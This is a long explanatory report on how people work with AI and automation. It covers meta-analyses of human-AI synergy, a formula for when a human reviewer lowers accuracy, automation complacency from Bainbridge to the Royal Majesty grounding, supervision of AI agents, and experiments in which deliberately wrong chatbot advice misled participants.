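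The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in about 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. For these warnings, relying too little on the tool seems to have been a bigger problem than relying on it too much.

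### Lay people with medical chatbots

Unlike clinical officers writing a patient's notes, patients describing their own symptoms to a chatbot may not know what to include. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any other source, such as a search engine.

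| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People with a model** | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| **Control group** | more often than people with a model | about the same as people with a model |

The models alone were far better at naming conditions than the people using them, who did no better than the control group on either question. This trial therefore found neither augmentation nor synergy.

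Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. The researchers gave the models the full scenario when testing them alone, but participants chose what to mention. One participant with a gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) also says that people seeking the cause of their symptoms may not know which details would help.

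Users also often left out relevant conditions that the models had suggested. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of its conversations, roughly twice as often as its users gave one in their final answers. The models typically suggested several conditions, and users had to choose among them without the knowledge to do so. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between chatbots' answers to patients' questions, while ten lay people rated all the chatbots favourably and about equally. The sample was very small, but the finding is consistent with the larger trial.

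The support agents had neither problem. Their assistant read the customer's messages directly, so nobody had to summarise them, and the agents had some training in recognising a useful reply. Newer chatbots are better at asking for missing details than the ones Bean and colleagues tested, which should reduce the first problem. But a high score on a medical exam is not enough to show that a model will help the people who consult it.

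### Beating the better of the two

Experiments on synergy need to measure how people perform alone, how AI performs alone, and how the two perform together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that did this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combined their 370 comparisons using *Hedges' g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

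On average, people with AI did better in the experiments than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). If accuracy on these tasks were all that mattered, it would have been better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination performed considerably worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), although it beat people alone by more than usual (*g* = 0.74).

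One experiment in the review gave people the same kind of AI advice on different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own answer. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging when the AI is wrong.

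The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did somewhat better (*g* = 0.19), although only 34 of the comparisons were of this kind and the gain could have been due to chance. In creative work, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person picked one.

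These findings come from research up to mid-2023, mostly on systems that classified things or made predictions, few of which were chatbots. AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks, so the favourable case, in which the person outperforms the AI, is now less common.

### Giving people a chance to learn

People in these experiments may have used AI badly because they had no opportunity to learn how to use it well. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the design of the experiments in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without any practice or feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers had experiments that gave feedback.

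Synergy was slightly positive on average when participants got feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly negative when they didn't (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was reliably different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may make wrong advice more convincing, while feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

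The evidence for this is tentative. Only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations, and none of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also point out that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable. A support agent often learns within minutes whether a customer's problem is solved, while a parole board never learns how the prisoners it kept in prison would have behaved outside.

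### Trials with generative AI

If chatbots were easier to work with than older systems, synergy should have become more common. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

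The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few researchers measured how the AI did alone. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. The agents could have made mistakes, although a different company's model checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models. Even so, the results of two largely separate bodies of research now agree.

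Medical studies have produced similar results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve on such results by changing how doctors and AI work together (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticise both sets of diagnoses. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

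Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The gap between the AI and the doctors using it could be due to chance, but there was no sign that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), which used the same cases and scoring, found that doctors with an ordinary chatbot did no better than doctors without one. The new way of working together seems to have helped doctors in a way the ordinary chatbot did not, though the two trials involved different doctors.

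The most encouraging evidence comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. People alone got about 56% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. People with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone.

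People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so copying its answers cannot explain all of the improvement. A wrong answer from the AI might still have contained a useful step, or a person's objection might have led it to correct its answer. People who were better at working out what information the AI had got more from it, though they were no better than others at solving problems alone. Weaker problem-solvers gained the most, as the weaker support agents had.

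Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to older experiments in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply to it. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to question the AI may explain the difference, although the experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. Both chatbots were far behind the best models of late 2026, and conversation has less room to improve results when a model is nearly always right.

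### How a reviewer can lower accuracy

It may seem odd that adding a competent person could make a good AI system less accurate. The arithmetic is simple, however. Suppose an AI recommends an answer in every case and a person makes the final decision. Three numbers then determine how accurate the final decisions are:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy.
- *f* is the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is right.
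- *r* is the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is wrong.

The AI is right in a share *a* of the cases, and the person keeps a share *f* of those right. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*, and the person rescues a share *r* of those. So:

team accuracy = *af* + (1 − *a*)*r*

Without the reviewer, accuracy would simply be *a*. The reviewer improves on it only if she rescues more cases than she spoils:

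(1 − *a*)*r* > *a*(1 − *f*)

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 93% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, the team's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.857, which is worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 20 of the AI's 100 mistakes but spoils 63 of its 900 right answers. She is much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so her judgement has some value, but there are nine times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

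A more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If the AI is right 99% of the time and she still corrects 20% of its mistakes, she fixes only 2 cases in 1,000. To come out ahead, she can get no more than one of the 990 cases the AI got right wrong, so *f* must exceed about 0.998. The table gives the threshold for *f* in other situations.

| AI's accuracy (*a*) | If she corrects 20% of its mistakes | If she corrects 50% of its mistakes |
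|---|---|---|
| **0.70** | 0.914 | 0.786 |
| **0.90** | 0.978 | 0.944 |
| **0.99** | 0.998 | 0.995 |

A reviewer who approves everything has an *f* of 1 and an *r* of 0, so the team is exactly as accurate as the machine alone (*a*), and she adds only cost and delay. Like Grove and Meehl's admissions committee, a reviewer makes a difference only when she disagrees with the machine, and her value depends on how often she is right when she does.

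In the bird experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time and the human-AI team 90%. Even if people never changed a right answer to a wrong one, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Few reviewers of a highly accurate system are likely to do as well, because its remaining mistakes will often be on cases that people find difficult too.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 46 physicians answered 736 questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI system that cited its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. But the study's counts imply that the AI itself was right on 644 of the 736 questions, or 87.5%, which is better than the physicians did with its help.

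Of the 644 questions that the AI got right, the physicians answered 577 correctly, so *f* was about 0.90. Of the 92 that the AI got wrong, they answered 31 correctly, so *r* was about 0.34. They therefore got 31 questions right that the AI had missed, but missed 67 that it had got right, and finished with 36 fewer correct answers than the AI. The physicians had got most of those 67 wrong at first and still got them wrong after seeing the correct advice.

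*r* also depends on how the AI presents its mistakes. When the AI was wrong and none of its citations seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When a citation did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23. The samples are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations were supportive, but the results suggest that *f* and *r* are not fixed traits of a reviewer.

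Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports the argument that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse. The formula supports this if physicians review every case and have the final word, and if all mistakes matter equally, but many real arrangements don't meet these conditions.

### What the formula leaves out

Mistakes are rarely equally bad. In the example with the 90% accurate AI, the reviewer corrects 20 mistakes and introduces 63. She still does more good than harm if each mistake she corrects would have been more than about three times as harmful as each one she introduces. In cancer screening, a missed tumour can be fatal, while a false alarm may mean another scan and an anxious week. A reviewer who mostly catches missed tumours but raises more false alarms could lower accuracy and still save lives. A hospital would have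 to count missed tumours and false alarms separately to know whether its reviewers do this.

The person may also have information that the AI lacks. In most experiments the person and the AI get the same picture or text, but the Kenyan officer had a stethoscope and the software had only her notes. A patient may mention an allergy that is missing from the record, or a loan officer may know that a local factory is about to close. Laboratory estimates of *r* can be too low for such cases. The person could give the AI the information, but only if she realises that it matters, and participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues often did not.

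The formula also treats the AI's accuracy as fixed, but in a conversation it depends partly on the person. The same models that named a relevant condition 95% of the time from a full scenario did much worse with lay people's descriptions. Doctors can influence an AI's answers too. In the cases Everett and colleagues sampled, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when the doctor did. A second opinion that follows the first so closely is less likely to reveal the doctor's mistakes.

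Finally, the person can decide only the hard cases and leave the rest to the AI. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases with 90% accuracy. Its stated confidence sorts them into 800 easy cases, where it is right 97% of the time, and 200 hard ones, where it is right 62% of the time. If a person who is right on 75% of the hard cases decides those instead, the total rises from 900 right answers to 926. This is synergy, even if the person is less accurate than the AI over all 1,000 cases. It works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and the person is more accurate than the AI on the cases it hands over.

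Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and more synergy where people and AI divided the work, although those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

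Another option is to combine independent answers using a rule, so that nobody has to decide whom to believe. The *Editor's Pick* from UCSF CODEX, a centre for improving diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues that pooled diagnoses from clinicians and language models. The pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those of either group alone. However, a doctor who had already read and adopted the AI's answer would add little to the pool.

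## Why do people stop checking a reliable machine?

In the formula for team accuracy, *r*, the chance that the final answer is right when the AI is wrong, is a fixed number. But a reviewer can correct only the mistakes she notices, and people tend to look less closely at a machine that has worked well for a long time. *Automation complacency* means monitoring a machine less closely than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Pilots, ships' officers and control-room operators had this problem decades before people began supervising chatbots.

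### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers often automate a process because they think its human operators are unreliable. But they leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operators therefore get the hardest cases, often with little support, even though the designers trusted them least.

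People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Operators at some plants had to keep a log so that they would look at the readings, but Bainbridge points out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

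Even an operator who never loses concentration may be unable to check the machine. A computer can weigh more factors than she can, and faster, so she cannot repeat its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If the employer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why the operator's sense of what looks acceptable should be good enough either.

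Taking over from a machine is also hard. The operator needs skills that fade without practice, as a later section discusses, and needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge describes operators of manual plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time to prepare.

The machine may even have hidden the problem. If a tank starts to leak, an automatic controller can keep the level steady by pumping harder, so the level looks normal until the pump reaches its limit.

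Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems be designed to fail obviously, and that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least experience of stepping in. But she advised against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. In one study she cites, operators who distrusted a computer's help made every decision themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

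### Complacency in the laboratory

Bainbridge offered arguments and examples. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided experimental evidence. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

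After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at noticing a routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it kept changing. Some of the constant routines had low reliability, which suggests that people relax with a predictable machine even if it is not especially good.

When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Competing tasks, rather than tedium, therefore seem to have caused the missed failures. But the sessions lasted only about half an hour, which is as long as Bainbridge thought people could keep watch, so tedium could still matter over a full shift.

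Students in Skitka's flight simulation had a similar mixture of tasks. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, which took most of their attention, while watching gauges and pressing a button when they passed points on a map. Those who had a monitoring aid often missed events that it failed to announce. They differed a great deal in how readily they obeyed the aid when it was wrong. Nearly a quarter followed all six of its false instructions, and only one student followed none.

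Professional pilots can make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alert system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine. Yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

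### How attention drifts away

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argue that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central part in both. Consider an operator at a waterworks who oversees an automatic pump controller while she answers the phone and writes reports:

1. Her tasks compete for her attention. The phone rings until she answers it, but the controller makes no demands.
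2. Whenever she looks at the controller, it is working properly, so looking seems to achieve nothing.
3. She begins to look less often, or glances at the display without taking in what it shows.
4. For weeks, nothing goes wrong. Her neglect costs her nothing, which strengthens the habit.
5. The controller fails, and she notices late or not at all.

Neglecting other information can lead to either kind of error. An operator who doesn't check the gauges can miss a fault when no alarm sounds, or act on a false alarm.

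The account fits the 1993 results well, because people missed failures when they had other work to do and the automation behaved predictably. It fits Skitka's results less well. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than students without the aid, but they steered no better and found the work just as difficult.

According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues also suggested that people take mental shortcuts when they can and treat a computer as an authority. People may also make less effort when they share a job with a machine, just as they cheer less loudly in a crowd than alone. If so, giving the waterworks operator fewer phone calls would not be enough, because she would still feel that the controller was partly responsible for the pumps.

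Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

This may be slightly too pessimistic about training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Trained people can remember to check a false instruction when they receive one, but nothing prompts them to check when an alarm fails to sound. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error.

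### More automation, harder failures

Machines can take over a small or large part of a job. A hospital system might only flag abnormal symptoms, or it might also combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver the drug through a pump. The degree of automation is higher when the machine handles later stages of the job or acts more independently within a stage. Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that compared higher and lower degrees of automation.

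They measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which is +1 if an outcome always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| **Performance when the automation works** | +0.51 |
| **Performance when it breaks down and people take over** | −0.34 |
| **Workload, as people rate it** | −0.24 |
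| **Awareness of what is going on** | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and make breakdowns harder to handle. The correlations measure how consistent these effects were but not how large, so they don't show whether the routine gains outweigh the occasional losses.

The trade-off looked sharpest when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so people who still do it are better prepared to take over. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence.

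Most participants were students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning think the 18 experiments were reasonably chosen, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex system. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technologies differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. A nuclear plant's designers could reasonably treat the trade-off as a warning, but they would need to test their own control room.

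### When looking less is the right policy

The experiments counted missed failures, but a missed failure does not prove complacency, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in 2000. Someone watching several things should look less often at those that rarely go wrong, so she will sometimes miss a failure even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To show that she was complacent, researchers would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that the word blames the operator when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

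A simple model shows what a standard of proper monitoring might look like. Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worth making if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a warehouse clerk checks the orders a program places with suppliers. One order in 200 is wrong, and a wrong order costs $300 to fix. Each check takes $1 of her time and catches 80% of errors. The average benefit of a check is 0.005 × 0.8 × $300 = $1.20, so she should check every order. If a new version of the program gets one order in 1,000 wrong, the benefit falls to 24 cents, and she should stop.

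The table shows the total cost of errors and checking over 1,000 orders. In the last row, the orders are for vaccines, and each mistake costs $20,000.

| | Check nothing | Check everything |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 200 wrong, $300 each** | $1,500 | $1,300 |
| **1 in 1,000 wrong, $300 each** | $300 | $1,060 |
| **1 in 1,000 wrong, $20,000 each** | $20,000 | $5,000 |

A clerk who uses the new version and checks none of the ordinary orders will let through about one wrong order in every 1,000. A manager who investigates only that order may well call her complacent, although checking every order would have cost more than three times as much as checking none. The manager would be right if the clerk also left vaccine orders unchecked.

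The clerk also has to know how often the program errs, and her own experience is a poor guide when errors are rare. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate after *n* cases without an error could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 500 correct orders in a row, the program might still get 1 in 167 wrong. For vaccine orders, checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 1 in 16,000, and she would need about 48,000 correct orders in a row to be confident that it is. She would also have to check those orders, because otherwise she could count a mistake as a correct order.

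People often draw much bolder conclusions from much less experience. Aerossurance describes a near miss in 2015 near Doncaster, in England, where railway workers walked back along a line that was open to trains. They had done so earlier that day without incident and assumed they could do it again after lunch. The article recommends safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's distinction between people who fail to see a risk and those who see it and accept it. In the clerk's case, the first mistake would be to underestimate *p* or *L*, which better information could correct. The second would be to accept too large a loss, perhaps because somebody else will bear it.

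In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to set a standard for monitoring in the flight simulation. They calculated the best way for participants to divide their attention, and found that it was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to results from an earlier experiment, participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The result depends on the penalties the model assigns to different ways of looking, but it shows that poor monitoring can have causes other than growing complacency.

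The clerk may also get worse at spotting errors as they become rarer. If she catches only 20% of mistakes in the vaccine orders, checking everything costs $17,000 instead of $5,000. That is still better than checking nothing, but most of the loss remains. An automatic warning about unusual quantities might save far more than asking her to concentrate harder.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

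The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, mentioned earlier as a case of over-reliance, left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Within about an hour, its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal. After the accident that followed, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the cable had separated from the antenna. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) ask why anyone had routed the cable so badly and why nobody had noticed that it was at risk.

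Without a signal, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. This method did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver gave a brief alarm and showed the change in small letters on its display, but nobody on the bridge noticed. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimated positions.

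The officers checked the ship's progress by plotting its position on a chart every hour, but they took the position from the same GPS receiver, so the plot always agreed with the planned route. The ship also had an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, which would have revealed the error. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and did not regularly compare the two.

On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy marking the approach to Boston. He saw a buoy on the radar at about the right time and place and assumed it was the right one, but it marked a wreck several miles away. The second officer, who took over later, never saw the next buoy on the route but told the captain he had. Lookouts then reported lights that should not have been there, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer still did not change course.

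At 10:25 p.m., the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers' monitoring was inadequate for any reasonable values of *p*, *d*, *L* and *c*, because comparing two instruments takes about a minute and a mistake could have endangered more than 1,500 people. They did keep checking, but their hourly plot had almost no chance of catching a GPS error because it compared the machine with itself. Plotting more often would not have helped.

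The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on automation as a cause, along with the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system, which partly supports Moray and Inagaki's argument. A receiver that sounded a loud alarm until somebody responded would probably have prevented the accident, even with the same officers on watch.

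People disagreed similarly about blame after an Uber test car, driving itself under a safety driver's supervision, struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, notes that the NTSB repeatedly named automation complacency as a factor. The consultant argues that nobody can hold the supervisor of a self-driving car to the same standard of vigilance as an ordinary driver.

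The evidence about ordinary drivers is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the car was partly driving itself.

### Approving an agent's actions

Office workers and programmers now face a version of the operator's job. An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, editing them and running commands, while a person supervises. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's observations to this kind of supervision. The pooled experiments found the sharpest trade-off when machines chose actions as well as analysing information, as agents do. Agents can also work too fast for anyone to follow.

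Many agents ask permission before certain actions. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, just as the waterworks operator stops looking at her pumps. Many programming agents also let users turn on automatic approval and step in only if they notice a problem.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work it does between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

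The figures fit better with people switching from inspecting each step to watching the work as a whole than with simple complacency. If users were only becoming complacent, we might expect them to interrupt less as they approved more. Switching can be sensible, because reading every request to open a file takes time and prevents little harm. But a command that deletes a customer database deserves a careful look even if the agent is almost always right.

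But automatic approval itself causes part of the rise in interruptions. New users can refuse a proposed action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they turn on automatic approval, interrupting becomes their main way to stop a mistake. The most experienced users may also differ in other ways, since people who trust the agent, or are good at supervising it, are more likely to keep using it.

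Interruptions also reveal only the problems that users noticed. Skitka could count what her students missed because she had planted the aid's failures herself. To find out whether experienced users supervise agents better, researchers would have to plant harmful actions in a safe test environment and count how many the users miss. They would need to plant them rarely, because users who expect them will check more carefully than they do at work.

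## What happens when a chatbot's advice is wrong?

Several research teams have deliberately put errors in a chatbot's advice, much as Skitka built failures into her monitoring aid. Unlike the students in her study, people usually choose when to consult a chatbot. A chatbot also gives reasons for its answers, and those reasons could expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

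Shaw and Nave, who introduced the idea of cognitive surrender, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants tried seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles.

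| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| **No chatbot** | 45.8% |
| **Chatbot available and right** | 71.0% |
| **Chatbot available and wrong** | 31.5% |

When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Those who had the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its advice was wrong. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident.

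The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of that influence, but it includes puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. If having the chatbot available made no difference on those puzzles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people did consult it. By the same calculation, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points.

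Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as cognitive surrender, although some participants may have reached the same wrong answer on their own before seeing the chatbot's.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right, and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. Hurried people with good advice therefore did much better than unhurried people with no advice. There was no reliable sign that hurrying made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

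The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. The same group received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

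Wrong advice still lowered accuracy a lot. Money and feedback raised accuracy from 42% to 64% on a puzzle without the chatbot, and from 31% to 46% when the chatbot was wrong. Participants with money and feedback were therefore about 19 points less accurate with wrong advice than with none, compared with about 12 points for the others. They caught more of the chatbot's mistakes, but wrong advice could also lower their accuracy further because they were more accurate without the chatbot. These gaps are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

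People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. Those who enjoy demanding thinking, or who did better on a short intelligence test, were better at resisting it, although these patterns did not appear in every experiment. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for trust. The researchers asked 295 people to say which of 80 faces were real and which were computer-generated, with guidance that was right half the time. Among people who believed the guidance came from AI, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at distinguishing real faces from generated ones. Trust in humans made no such difference among people who believed the guidance came from humans.

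### Losing "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people's answers were right or wrong, but people can also say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and always let them decline to answer. Few people write about such details online, so the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

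In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. The first of these experiments also measured confidence on a 100-point scale. Access to AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 without payments and from 38 to 74 with them. Money had no significant effect on how often people declined, possibly because they had read about the payments only once, at the start.

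The next experiment therefore reminded participants of the payments before every question. It produced these results:

| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI, no money** | 32% | 28% |
| **No AI, money** | 41% | 27% |
| **AI, no money** | 2% | 11% |
| **AI, money** | 8% | 16% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available. The prediction failed in all three experiments. In this one, money increased "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people with AI, money also reduced how often they consulted it, from 5.3 of the six questions to about 4.5, and made their answers more accurate. But even with money at stake, people with AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

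In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% when no money was at stake, and from 39% to 7% when it was. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

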